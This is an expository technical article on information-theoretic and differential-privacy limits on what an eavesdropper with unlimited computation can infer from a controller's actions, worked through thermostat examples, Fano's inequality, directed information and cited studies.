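# Limits on what an eavesdropper can infer from a controller's actions, even with unlimited computation

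## The controller, the eavesdropper and the private state

A controller is a device or program that reads the state of something and acts on the reading. A thermostat heats a house when someone is in, a navigation service picks a route from a driver's position, and scheduling software assigns shifts according to who is available. A person who watches these actions can therefore infer the readings. Control theorists, information theorists and machine-learning researchers have developed guarantees that limit this inference however much computing power the watcher has. Most are either differential privacy guarantees, which limit how much a change in the input can shift the probability of any output, or bounds on mutual information, which limit how much information the output gives about the input on average. Both rely chiefly on randomness in what the controller reads or does. This randomness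 usually makes the controller perform its own task less well, a loss called the control cost.

The private state, X, is the quantity that the controller uses and that its owner wants to hide, such as whether anyone is home. The action, U, is what the controller visibly does. Some systems also release a measurement, Y, which is often deliberately distorted. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the controller uses to choose an action from the information it has. The eavesdropper sees the actions or the released measurements and tries to infer X. By assumption, the eavesdropper also knows the policy and the system model, meaning how likely each state is and how the state responds to actions.

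Real systems leak in this way. Copos, Levitt and colleagues (2016), in *Is Anybody Home?*, analysed the network traffic of a Nest thermostat and could tell when it switched from "Home" mode to "Auto Away" with 88% accuracy, and when it switched back with 67%. Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, inferred much more with three Raspberry Pi computers and some simple scripts. Over three weeks, without decrypting anything, they worked out a resident's working hours, sleep and absences, and they noticed two overnight guests when two unfamiliar phones joined the network. Their study covers a single flat, with the receivers in its own living room, so it shows that a modestly skilled neighbour could do this but not how often it would work.

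The same problem arises with software agents. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web on their own. An agent visits 70 to 140 domains for each question. An internet provider that sees only the domains and the timing could recover more than 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in the user's prompt, and over several sessions up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The agents ran on the user's own machine and encryption hid the page contents, but the agents' actions, their choice of sites, still revealed this information.

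### Why nobody can encrypt a heater

Encryption can protect almost everything in a control system except the last step, the physical action. *Encrypted control for networked systems* (Schulze Darup, Alexandru and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which a sensor encrypts its reading x and sends it to a cloud computer. The computer uses a homomorphic cipher, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, to multiply x by a fixed number K without decrypting it. The actuator, the device that carries out the action, then decrypts the result and applies u = Kx. A faster design uses two cloud providers that do not cooperate. The sensor draws a random number r and sends x + r to one provider and r to the other. Each provider multiplies its number by K, and the actuator subtracts the second result from the first to get Kx. Neither provider learns anything about x.

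In both designs, outsiders can then observe what the actuator does. Anyone who can see the flue or the electricity meter can tell whether the heater is on. Encryption lets a receiver with the key read a message that is hidden from others, but no key can let the heater warm the room while appearing to be off from the street.

The party that computes the actions can infer even more. *Bidirectional Information Flow and the Roles of Privacy Masks in Cloud-Based Control* (Pedram, Tanaka and Hale, 2019) considers a cloud operator who sends commands to a client's plant and wants to know the plant's state. Suppose a room's next temperature is its present one plus the command, with no random disturbance. If the operator knows that the room started at 20 degrees and sends the commands +1, +1 and −0.5, they can calculate that it is now at 21.5 degrees, even if the client never reports a reading. Pedram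 and colleagues conclude that the client must distort the commands before applying them as well as the readings before sending them, at least when the plant has little or no randomness.

That leaves randomness as the means of hiding an action, and it has its own drawback. *Privacy-Preserving State Estimation in the Presence of Eavesdroppers*, a 2024 survey by Yan, Zhou and colleagues, compares cryptography with added noise. Cryptography preserves the accuracy of the data but needs a lot of computation, while added noise takes little computation but generally makes the data less accurate for the legitimate user too. A system can use both by distorting a reading and then sending the distorted version over an encrypted channel.

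### What "even with unbounded computation" means

Most of the ciphers in encrypted control rely on the assumption that certain computations are infeasible. ElGamal is secure if nobody can compute discrete logarithms in a suitable group, and Paillier if a problem related to factoring large numbers is hard. An encrypted reading may still contain information about the original, but under these assumptions nobody can extract it in a feasible time. Keys of a given length become less secure over time. Schulze Darup and colleagues reproduce recommendations from the US standards institute NIST under which a 1,024-bit key is already outdated, a 2,048-bit key is adequate until 2030, and later use requires 3,072 bits.

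An unbounded eavesdropper is one who can carry out any calculation. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which asks how secure a cipher is when the enemy has "unlimited time and manpower". The paper also assumes that the enemy knows the system in use, because "one must expect his system to be found out eventually". Shannon's enemy lacks the key, while the eavesdropper on a controller lacks only the outcome of the policy's random draws. Those draws must be truly unpredictable, because noise from a pseudorandom generator protects the state only if the eavesdropper's computation is limited.

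A guarantee against an eavesdropper with unlimited computation must depend only on the joint distribution of X and U, which gives the probability of every combination of private state and action. The policy and the system model determine this distribution. From it, the eavesdropper can calculate the posterior, which is the probability of each private state given the observed action. More computing power does not help after that, because every guess is a function of U, possibly combined with independent randomness, and processing U cannot create information about X that U lacked. This is the data-processing inequality.

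*Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) trains policies by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, against an adversary who knows the policy and the dynamics and has unlimited computation. The paper's guarantee limits what this adversary can infer, so it also holds for any adversary with less data or computing power.

Such a guarantee depends on an accurate model. If people are home more often than the model assumes, the calculated posterior is wrong, and so is any figure that depends on it. Shannon thought that in practical cryptography only extreme errors in the starting probabilities would matter much. In *Privacy-Enhanced Architecture for Occupancy-based HVAC Control*, a study of heating and cooling in offices, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2016) address this problem by assuming an insider with a great deal of side information,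 reasoning that a bound for the insider also covers anyone who knows less.

### One look at the heater

Take the simplest case. Someone is home or away with equal probability. When someone is home, the heater is on with probability q, and when nobody is, it is off with probability q. So q is the probability that the heater matches the truth. The eavesdropper looks once and sees that the heater is on. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

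P(home | on) = P(on | home) × P(home) / P(on)

The heater is on half the time overall, since ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, so the right-hand side equals q. At q = 0.75, the eavesdropper should now assign a 75% probability to someone being home.

The same step is often easier with odds. The probability ratio, P(on | home) / P(on | away) = q / (1 − q), compares how likely the observation is under each possibility. It is 3 at q = 0.75. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it, so the eavesdropper starts at 1 to 1 and ends at 3 to 1.

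At q = 0.75 the best guess is right 75% of the time, even with unlimited computation. A guessing rule has to name an answer for "on" and an answer for "off", so there are only four fixed rules. Always saying "home" or always saying "away" is right half the time. Following the heater is right 75% of the time, and contradicting it is right 25% of the time. Picking among these rules at random averages their accuracies, so it can't beat 75%.

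The starting probabilities matter as much as the policy. Suppose someone is home 90% of the time, with q still at 0.75. Seeing the heater on raises the probability of "home" to about 96%, and seeing it off lowers the probability to 75%. The best guess is "home" in both cases, and it is right 90% of the time, the same as without seeing the heater. Jia and colleagues found this effect in real location data from four people in an office building with 15 zones. An adversary with exact head-counts for every zone placed people correctly 96.81% of the time. When the head-counts were so distorted that they revealed almost nothing, the adversary still scored 77% by always answering that the person was outside the building. An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing how well a guesser would do with no observations.

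Entropy puts uncertainty itself on a scale. For a private state with possible values x,

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has 0. The conditional entropy H(X | U) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing the action. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X; U) = H(X) − H(X | U)

For the heater at even odds, H(X) is 1 bit. At q = 0.75, the remaining uncertainty is 0.811 bits, the same as for a 75–25 bet, so the observation gives the eavesdropper 0.189 bits of information about X.

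| q | Probability ratio | Best guess right | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.029 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 75% | 0.189 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90% | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 99% | 0.919 |
| 1 | unlimited | 100% | 1 |

The columns rise together but at very different rates. At q = 0.6, the eavesdropper has gained ten percentage points of accuracy from less than a thirtieth of a bit of information, so a leak that is small in bits can seem safer than it is.

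Mutual information is still arguably the natural measure. In *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, Calmon and Fawaz (2012) consider a passive but curious adversary who is penalized for guessing badly, and measure how much a release lowers that penalty. If the adversary states probabilities and the penalty is the logarithm of one over the probability given to the truth, the average reduction is exactly the mutual information. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014) builds on that framework and notes that when the mutual information is zero, no inference method can beat an uninformed guess.

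Shannon had named this limiting case perfect secrecy. A cipher has it if, for every message and every ciphertext, the probability the enemy assigns to the message after interception (the posterior) equals the probability assigned before (the prior). He proved that this holds exactly when the probability of each ciphertext is the same whatever the message. His smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and a key that is A or B with equal probability. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. An enemy who intercepts a 0 learns nothing about which message was sent. Shannon also showed that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

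For a controller, perfect secrecy requires that P(u | x) be the same for every private state x. The heater meets this condition at q = 0.5, or if it stays on all year. Shannon's receiver has the key and recovers the full message, so the only burden of perfect secrecy is sharing keys. The house has no key, so the heater can hide occupancy perfectly only if its actions do not depend on occupancy.

Some earlier work on control set a much weaker standard for secrecy. Research on opacity studies whether an outside observer can infer a secret about a system's behaviour, and its traditional test is whether the observer could ever be certain. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this test. Suppose that a system visits a secret state with probability 0.99 and avoids it with probability 0.01,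 and that the observations are the same either way. The system passes the test, even though the observer can be 99% sure that it visited the secret state. The paper therefore measures secrecy by conditional entropy, which in this case is only about 0.08 bits.

### Deleting the private variable from the input

Withholding X from the policy does not protect it when other inputs correlate with X. For example, Cundy and Ermon note that zip code correlates with race, and that a scheduling program that never sees medical records still sees availability and performance, which vary with health.

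Removing a controller's direct access to the private state can make that state easier to infer. Suppose that the manufacturer removes the occupancy sensor and makes the heater follow the hall light, which is on 90% of the time when someone is home and 10% of the time when nobody is. An eavesdropper who guesses occupancy from the heater is then right 90% of the time, compared with 75% when the heater read the occupancy sensor directly and then randomised.

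Reading X can even help the controller hide it. Suppose that when someone is home, the heater is on if the light is on and off otherwise, so it is on 90% of the time. When nobody is home, the heater is on whenever the light is on, and in eight out of nine cases when the light is off. It is then on at the same rate, 0.1 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.9, so a single observation of the heater reveals nothing about occupancy. This policy wastes a good deal of fuel, but a policy that sees only the light can make the heater independent of occupancy only by ignoring the light.

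Removing names protects privacy no better than removing variables. Jia and colleagues describe a building system that records only how many people are in each zone. If one of two people in a room leaves and the count in a private office goes up by one, an eavesdropper can use the office directory to identify who left. In their data, between 67% and 85% of each person's daily moves began or ended at that person's own office, and earlier researchers had recovered individual movements from such counts with more than 90% accuracy.

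Cundy and Ermon point out that a controller can also limit what an eavesdropper learns by changing the world it acts on. The scheduling program could spend money on assistive equipment that lets employees work any shift regardless of their medical condition. Shift assignments would then no longer need to depend on anyone's health.

### What the eavesdropper sees

Each guarantee applies to a particular view available to the eavesdropper, and Cundy and Ermon arrange four such views in order. In the table, S stands for the non-private state variables, and the subscript 1:T means every step from the first to the last.

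| The eavesdropper sees | and wants to know | Quantity to bound |
|---|---|---|
| one action | the private state at that moment | I(U_t; X_t) |
| all actions | the private state at one moment | I(U_1:T; X_t) |
| all actions | the whole history of the private state | I(U_1:T; X_1:T) |
| all actions and the other state variables | the whole history of the private state | I(U_1:T, S_1:T; X_1:T) |

Adding a variable to either side never lowers mutual information, so each quantity is at least as large as the one above it. A bound on the bottom row therefore covers all four, while a bound on the top row may not cover any of the others. Suppose that occupancy stays the same for two hours and that a fair coin toss determines the heater's first setting. In the second hour the heater repeats that setting if someone is home and reverses it if nobody is. Each setting alone is a fair coin toss and carries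 zero bits about occupancy, but anyone who sees both settings knows whether someone is home.

Ordinary leaks build up more gradually. Shannon gave the example of English text encrypted with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same secret amount. After one intercepted letter, the correct reading had a probability of 0.028, the frequency of the message's first letter in English. The probability rose to 0.11 after three letters and 0.37 after four, and after five only the correct reading remained.

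Seeing the other state variables can help an eavesdropper as much as having a long record. *Minimizing Information Leakage of Abrupt Changes in Stochastic Systems* (2021) deals with a system whose behaviour changes at a moment the controller wants to hide. The controller uses one policy before the change and another after it. If both policies are deterministic and they differ, an eavesdropper who sees states and actions together will sooner or later see an action that the old policy would never have taken in that state, so the level of privacy is zero.

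Hiding part of the record from the eavesdropper does not necessarily protect the controller much either. Jeong and colleagues' attack on research agents still worked when they masked 40% of the visited domains.

Cundy and Ermon mostly bound the quantity in the top row, which suits an adversary who observes the controller once and wants to infer only the current private state. But a neighbor across the street from a house with a thermostat sees the thermostat's actions all winter, and probably the lights and the parked car as well.

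## Proofs from mutual information

An upper bound on the mutual information between a controller's actions and a private state limits what an eavesdropper can infer by any method, regardless of computing power. For example, it limits what a neighbor can learn by watching a thermostat all winter. Two short theorems convert this bound, measured in bits, into a lower bound on the error rate of anyone who guesses the state from the actions. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) prove both in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*.

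### From bits to an error rate

The data-processing inequality, by which processing an action adds no information about the state, has a short proof. Call the eavesdropper's guess X̂. The eavesdropper works it out from the action U, perhaps with some coin tosses of their own. For someone who already knows U, the guess adds nothing about X, so H(X | U, X̂) = H(X | U). Extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average, so H(X | X̂) is at least H(X | U, X̂). Therefore

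I(X; X̂) = H(X) − H(X | X̂) ≤ H(X) − H(X | U, X̂) = H(X) − H(X | U) = I(X; U)

The route from U to X̂ plays no part in the proof, so the result holds for an eavesdropper with unlimited computation.

Fano's inequality, from the information theorist Robert Fano, links what remains unknown to the chance of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the guess is wrong and M the number of possible states. Someone who knows the guess but not the state could find the state by asking two questions. Is the guess right? The answer carries at most h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. If the guess is wrong, which of the other states is the true one? That question arises with probability p, and its answer carries at most log₂(M − 1) bits. So

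H(X | X̂) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(M − 1)

The data-processing inequality puts a floor under the left-hand side, because H(X | X̂) = H(X) − I(X; X̂) is at least H(X) − I(X; U). Together they give

h(p) + p log₂(M − 1) ≥ H(X) − I(X; U)

Suppose that a person is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and that the heating reveals at most 0.5 bit about which one. Then H(X) is 2 bits, and the error rate p must satisfy h(p) + 1.585p ≥ 1.5. This means that any guesser is wrong at least about 35.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who sees nothing.

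Half a bit is a quarter of the total uncertainty, but it can raise the eavesdropper's success rate from 25% to 64.5%. This happens if the controller heats the right room with probability 0.645 and each of the others with probability 0.118, and the eavesdropper guesses the heated room. Other policies that leak half a bit help the eavesdropper less. For example, if the heating only distinguishes upstairs from downstairs, with two rooms on each floor, and shows the correct floor 89% of the time, the best guess at the room is right only 44.5% of the time.

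Textbooks often give a simpler form of the inequality for equally likely states, p ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M, with I in bits. It guarantees an error rate of only 25% in the four-room case, and with two states it guarantees nothing, as Scarlett and Cevher point out. The full form gives the exact error rate for the heater that matches occupancy with probability 0.75. The heater leaks 0.189 bits, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about occupancy, and h(p) reaches 0.811 at p = 0.25, the true error rate.

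The full form is looser when some states are much more likely than others. If someone is home 90% of the time, the same heater reveals 0.07 bits, and the inequality guarantees an error rate of at least 7.9%, while even the best guesser is wrong 10% of the time. The bound is valid but understates the protection.

Some wrong guesses may hurt an eavesdropper more than others. A burglar, for instance, loses more by wrongly guessing "away" than by wrongly guessing "home". *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) proves a limit for any such measure of loss whose size never exceeds L. Seeing the release lowers the eavesdropper's expected loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I, where I is the leaked information in nats. The limit is loose. If losses run from 0 to 1, a leak of half a bit gives a limit of about 1.7, which is uninformative because the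 loss can't fall by more than 1. A leak of 0.01 bit gives 0.24.

The heater at even odds follows the same square-root pattern, since a leak of only about 2δ² nats can raise the eavesdropper's accuracy by δ. To halve that gain, the designer has to cut the leak to about a quarter.

### When the state is a number

A guess at a temperature or a position is almost never exactly right, so it is useful to bound its average error. The distortion-rate function D(γ) is the smallest average error of any guess that shares at most γ bits of information with the true value X. By the data-processing inequality, a guess based on U shares at most I(X; U) bits with X, so its average error is at least D(I(X; U)).

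The function has a simple formula when X follows a normal distribution with variance σ² and the error is squared distance. For a continuous quantity, entropy uses the probability density in place of the probability, and a normal distribution has entropy ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal one has the highest entropy. If the mean squared error is D, the uncertainty left after the guess is therefore at most ½ log₂(2πeD), and subtracting gives

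I(X; U) ≥ ½ log₂(σ²/D), or equivalently D ≥ σ² · 2^(−2I)

Each extra bit leaked can at best halve the eavesdropper's typical error. If a room's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the root-mean-square error is at least 1.4 degrees after a leak of half a bit, 1 degree after one bit, and a quarter of a degree after three bits. A controller that releases the temperature plus normal noise of equal variance leaks exactly half a bit, and the best estimate from that release has a root-mean-square error of 1.4 degrees, the minimum for half a bit.

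*Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends Fano's inequality to guesses that only have to be close to the true state, first for discrete states and then for continuous ones. Suppose a car is equally likely to be anywhere on a 64 km road, and a guess counts as right if it is within 500 m. Any guess covers at most 1 km, a sixty-fourth of the road. If a navigation service's instructions reveal 2 bits about the car's position, the guess is wrong at least 1 − (2 + 1)/log₂ 64 = 1/2 of the time.

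### Repeated releases and feedback

A controller usually acts repeatedly. Tanaka, Skoglund and colleagues (2017), in *Directed Information as Privacy Measure in Cloud-based Control*, study a client who sends a cloud operator a distorted reading Y_t of a private state X_t at every step and receives a command U_t. The operator follows the agreed algorithm but also tries to infer the state. In one example, households store spare solar power in a shared battery, whose operator sees the power flow in and out.

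Measuring the leak I(X_t; Y_t) separately at each step and adding up the results can miss a leak entirely or count it many times. The sum is zero for the heater that reveals occupancy by repeating or reversing a coin toss. If a client draws the noise once and sends the same distorted reading ten times, the operator learns no more than from one reading, but the sum is ten times as large.

Using the mutual information between the whole history of states and the whole history of releases does not fix this, because with feedback it also includes information that flows from releases to later states. Suppose the client's first release is a fair coin toss, independent of everything before it, and the operator turns the heating on if the coin lands heads. Whether the room is warm in the next hour then depends entirely on the coin. The release shares a full bit with the history of the room, although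 the client disclosed nothing about the room when sending it.

Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced, counts only the flow from states to releases. Write X_1:t for the states from step 1 to step t, and I(X; Y | Z) for the drop in uncertainty about X that Y brings to someone who already knows Z. The directed information from the states to the releases is then

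I(X_1:T → Y_1:T) = Σ I(X_1:t; Y_t | Y_1:t−1), summed over t from 1 to T

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, recount a conservation law that connects it to ordinary mutual information:

I(X_1:T; Y_1:T) = I(X_1:T → Y_1:T) + I(Y_1:T−1 → X_1:T)

The last term measures the information that flows back from earlier releases to later states. In the coin example, it equals the whole bit. Without feedback it is zero, so directed information equals mutual information.

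The operator also knows the commands already sent, so a further refinement takes them as given:

I(X_1:T → Y_1:T ‖ U_1:T−1) = Σ I(X_1:t; Y_t | Y_1:t−1, U_1:t−1)

This is causally conditioned directed information, which Gerhard Kramer introduced. Each term measures how much the new release adds to what someone with every earlier release and command knows about the state's history so far.

The data-processing inequality has counterparts inside the loop. Tanaka and colleagues prove that the directed information from the states to the actions never exceeds the causally conditioned quantity, so an operator's log of releases reveals at least as much, by this measure, as the actions computed from it. *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems* (2013) proves more generally that the directed information between signals in a feedback loop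 falls as the signals get further apart around the loop. The result holds for nonlinear and time-varying systems and noise of any distribution. It requires only that no component respond to the future and that the loop contain a delay of at least one step.

### Four postulates and the measure that follows

Tanaka and colleagues also argue that causally conditioned directed information is the only acceptable measure if one accepts four postulates:

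1. The privacy loss from a release is the average amount by which it lowers an observer's expected loss, when the observer predicts the private variable as well as possible both before and after seeing the release.
2. If a transformed version of the private variable keeps everything that bears on the release, the loss is the same for the transformed version as for the original.
3. At step t, the history of the state up to t is private, and all earlier releases and commands are public.
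4. The expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses at each step.

The proof depends mostly on Postulate 2. The gain in guessing accuracy, for example, is a measure that fails it. If "home" and "away" are equally likely, seeing a heater that matches occupancy 75% of the time raises accuracy by 25 percentage points. Suppose "home" is instead recorded as "upstairs" or "downstairs", decided by a coin flip that doesn't affect the heater. The best blind guess is still "away", which is right half the time. When the heater is on, each floor has a probability of only 37.5%, so the best guess is right 56.25% of the time overall. The gain is now only 6.25 points, although the heater reveals the same information as before. Mutual information is 0.189 bits in both cases.

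Jiao and colleagues prove that if the private variable has three or more possible values, every measure that satisfies Postulates 1 and 2 is a constant multiple of mutual information. Postulate 3 specifies what the operator already knows at step t, so the loss at that step must be I(X_1:t; Y_t | Y_1:t−1, U_1:t−1). Under Postulate 4, the total loss is the sum of the losses at each step, which is causally conditioned directed information.

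The theorem does not single out mutual information for a variable with two values, such as whether someone is home at a single time step. Jiao and colleagues show that a whole family of measures, including guessing accuracy, satisfies the same requirement in that case. The theorem applies from the second step, because a two-hour history of occupancy has four possible values.

All four postulates are open to dispute. Postulate 1 averages over releases, so a rare but total disclosure may hardly affect the result. Tanaka and colleagues mention an alternative based on the most revealing release. Postulate 2 keeps the observer's loss function fixed while the states change names, so it rules out any measure that treats "at the oncologist" as a more serious secret than "at the supermarket", a distinction many people would want. Postulate 4 treats one full bit about a single evening as equal to a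 tenth of a bit about each of ten evenings, and a person with one thing to hide might disagree.

Postulate 3 matters most in practice. Pedram and colleagues' cloud operator could calculate a room's temperature from its starting temperature and the commands alone. Because the commands count as public, the measure counts this inference as zero loss. The measure is therefore reasonable for quantifying what the client discloses, but it doesn't show whether the temperature stays secret. Tanaka and colleagues sketch a general design in which the client also alters the commands before applying them, but they derive their measure only for the simpler design, in which the client distorts only the readings.

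They do not claim that theirs are the only reasonable postulates, and they propose checking them against real privacy attacks. The dispute affects whether mutual information is a good measure of harm, but Fano's inequality and the distortion-rate bound are theorems about mutual information and hold either way.

### Guessing the present and guessing the past

An eavesdropper who estimates the current state from the record so far is filtering. Smoothing, the stronger attack, uses later observations to revise estimates of earlier states.

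Suppose that occupancy changes from one hour to the next with probability 10%, and that each hour the heater independently matches occupancy with probability 75%. Over three hours, the heater is on, then off, then on. At the end of the second hour, an eavesdropper should put the probability that someone was home during that hour at 44%, so "away" is the better guess. After the third hour, the probability rises to 64%, making "home" the better guess. Averaged over all possible three-hour records, the best guess about the second hour is right 75% of the time if made immediately and 80.5% if made an hour later.

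*Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (2026) computes the gap exactly for a randomly changing state that observations reveal perfectly, but only at random moments. A smoother needs only the nearest observation before the time in question and the nearest one after it. A filter has just the earlier one, so more uncertainty remains.

In the scheme of Tanaka and colleagues, the leak γ_t at step t limits how accurately the operator can guess, at that step, the history X_1:t. The average error of the guess is at least the distortion-rate function at γ_t. For a discrete state, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate that depends on H(X_1:t | Y_1:t−1, U_1:t−1) − γ_t, the uncertainty left by the earlier record minus the new leak. Neither bound covers a guess about step t made later, such as at step t + 10. A small γ_t also gives little protection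 if the operator can already infer the history from the earlier record.

In *Smoothing-Averse Control*, Molloy and Nair (2021) warn that designs based on directed information can leak to smoothers, which tracking and robot-localisation systems already use widely. They measure protection by the uncertainty that remains about the entire trajectory, and they prove that it splits into a sum over time, which makes it usable as a planning objective. For a system whose next state depends only on the present state and command, the sum can be written as

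H(X_1:T | Y_1:T, U_1:T−1) = Σ H(X_t | X_t−1, U_t−1) − Σ I(X_t; Y_t | Y_1:t−1, U_1:t−1)

with the plain H(X_1) as the first term. The part after the minus sign is the causally conditioned directed information, because each measurement in their model depends only on the current state and the last command. The part before it is the unpredictability of the system's own movement.

The formula shows that their warning applies when the controller's actions affect how unpredictable the system is. A linear system with a fixed level of random disturbance is equally unpredictable whatever the controller does, so minimising directed information also maximises the smoother's uncertainty. But a robot might be able to choose between a dry floor, where it goes where it steers, and ice, where it slides. A design that only minimises directed information might send it across the dry floor, where measurements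 add little because its position is already predictable, and the eavesdropper would then know its route.

A cap on the mutual information between the whole private trajectory and the whole record also limits what later observations can reveal. Weng, Nekouei and Johansson (2023) use this measure in *Optimal Privacy-Aware Dynamic Estimation*. When the mutual information equals the trajectory's entropy, an eavesdropper can reconstruct the trajectory in full.

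A trajectory cap can still leave a single moment exposed. If a day has 24 independent hours, each equally likely to be occupied or not, and the cap is 1 bit for the day, then by Fano's inequality anyone who tries to reconstruct the whole day fails at least 92% of the time. But the controller's actions could still reveal with certainty whether the house was empty at 8 p.m., as long as they revealed nothing else. An owner who worries about particular moments needs a cap on I(X_t; U_1:T) for each of them.

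### When the release is an estimate

Many systems publish an estimate of a state instead of raw readings, and the estimate can reveal something that nobody measured. Weng and colleagues simulate the carbon dioxide level in a building, which rises with the number of people inside. A standard statistical estimator tracks the number of occupants closely from the sensor's readings. To hide that number, their own estimator chooses each output at random, with probabilities that depend on the readings and on what an eavesdropper would believe after the earlier outputs. This feedback, which an ordinary estimator lacks, makes their estimator also a controller of the eavesdropper's belief.

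A more accurate estimator can leak more about a secret. The Kalman filter computes the most accurate running estimate of a linear system with Gaussian noise. *Design of Privacy-Preserving Estimators Under Prior Information Exposure* (2026) finds that it leaks the most of all stable linear estimators of the same form when the system adds no noise to its output and the secret is a linear function of the published quantity. This is because a better estimate of the published quantity is also a better estimate of the secret. The same reasoning applies to mutual information, although the paper uses pointwise maximal leakage, which is measured for each single output instead of on average. The ranking can change if the secret is not a function of what the system publishes.

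The private variable can also be something other than a physical state. In *Privacy-Preserving State Estimation with Crowd Sensors*, Farokhi (2025) hides which sensor contributed to an estimate. For example, phones or cars may take turns supplying traffic readings, and an unusually accurate estimate can reveal that a particular device was there. Farokhi measures the mutual information per step between the sequence of sensors and the sequence of estimates, for an eavesdropper who also knows the true state. Real eavesdroppers know less, so this figure is an upper limit for them.

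Farokhi's example has two rooms and two sensors that take random turns, with noise variances of 0.1 and 0.01. The eavesdropper guesses that the noisier sensor was used whenever the estimate's error exceeds a threshold. With no protective noise, this rule is right two-thirds of the time, compared with half for blind guessing. His formula limits the leak in this case to 0.40 bits per step, so by Fano's inequality no rule can be right more than 85% of the time. The best possible rule is right 75% of the time. An eavesdropper who knows the true state and two successive estimates can calculate the sensor's own error and guess from its size.

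Farokhi proves that enough added noise can reduce the leak below any chosen level. Adding noise of variance 0.1 to the first room's estimate at each step lowers the limit to 0.004 bits, so no guessing rule can be right more than about 53.5% of the time. The same noise raises the typical error in that room's estimate from about 0.14 to 0.39 degrees.

### What the proofs need to know

All these guarantees depend on the true joint distribution of states and releases. In *On Privacy of Dynamical Systems*, Murguia, Shames and colleagues (2019) assume an eavesdropper who knows the system's equations, the noise levels and the method of distortion. They choose the distortion that leaks least about the part of the state the owner wants to hide, such as the speed of a car that reports only its position. The designer therefore has to know the system as well as the eavesdropper does.

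A mistake in the model can make the guarantee false. Suppose the heater's designer believed that occupancy in one hour is independent of occupancy in the next. The designer would then calculate that nobody could do better than 75% for any hour, however long they watched. If occupancy really changes only 10% of the time, three hours of watching already gives 80.5%. Errors about noise can also make the guarantee false. *Privacy protection under the exposure of systems' prior information* (2025) analyses an eavesdropper who runs a Kalman filter and finds that random disturbances in the system itself help to hide its state, so a designer who overestimates them will overstate the protection.

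Tanaka and colleagues call the need for an exact model a weakness compared with differential privacy, which requires no prior knowledge of the system. They add that control engineers often have a good model and should use it.

Scarlett and Cevher list an upper bound on mutual information that doesn't require starting probabilities. It compares the distributions of actions under each pair of states using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the probability ratio between two distributions. The mutual information can't exceed the largest divergence over all pairs, however likely each state is. For the heater that matches occupancy 75% of the time, this bound is 0.79 bits, however often the household is home. The bound is loose, since the true maximum for a single observation is 0.189 bits. To apply it over time, the designer has to compare pairs of whole histories, which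 requires knowing how the system turns each history into actions, but not which histories are likely.

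## Proofs from differential privacy

Like the bound based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, differential privacy compares pairs of states and needs no starting probabilities, but it limits the worst case instead of an average. Computer scientists developed it for databases, and Le Ny and Pappas (2012), in *Differentially Private Filtering*, extended it to signals that change over time. A mechanism M is any random rule that turns an input into an output. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two adjacent inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

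P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

Adjacency specifies which pairs of inputs must be hard to tell apart. For the heater there is only one pair, "home" and "away". If the heater matches occupancy 75% of the time, the probability ratio is 3, so the heater is differentially private with δ = 0 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. This limit on the ratio doesn't depend on how often someone is home, but the mutual information does. Le Ny and Pappas prefer differential privacy because a guarantee based on average information requires a statistical model of everything the eavesdropper might know, including facts that only come out later.

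The parameter δ allows rare outputs to exceed the ratio bound. A sensor that publishes the exact state with probability 5%, and otherwise publishes a blank, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05. According to *Design of Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Controllers* (Kawano and Cao, 2019), control papers have used values of δ from 0.01 to 0.05, which is high if the state is sensitive.

### From ε to a limit on any test

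Suppose an eavesdropper must decide between two adjacent inputs x and x′. Let a be the probability of answering x′ when the truth is x, and b the probability of the opposite mistake. Applying the definition to the set S of outputs that lead to the answer x gives 1 − a ≤ e^ε · b + δ. Swapping the inputs gives 1 − b ≤ e^ε · a + δ. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) shows conversely that if every test obeys these two inequalities for every adjacent pair, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

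Adding the inequalities shows that the average error, (a + b)/2, is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). So if the two inputs are equally likely, no test can identify the correct one with probability greater than (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

| ε (with δ = 0) | Largest probability ratio | Best possible guess between two equally likely inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
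| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3 | 75% |
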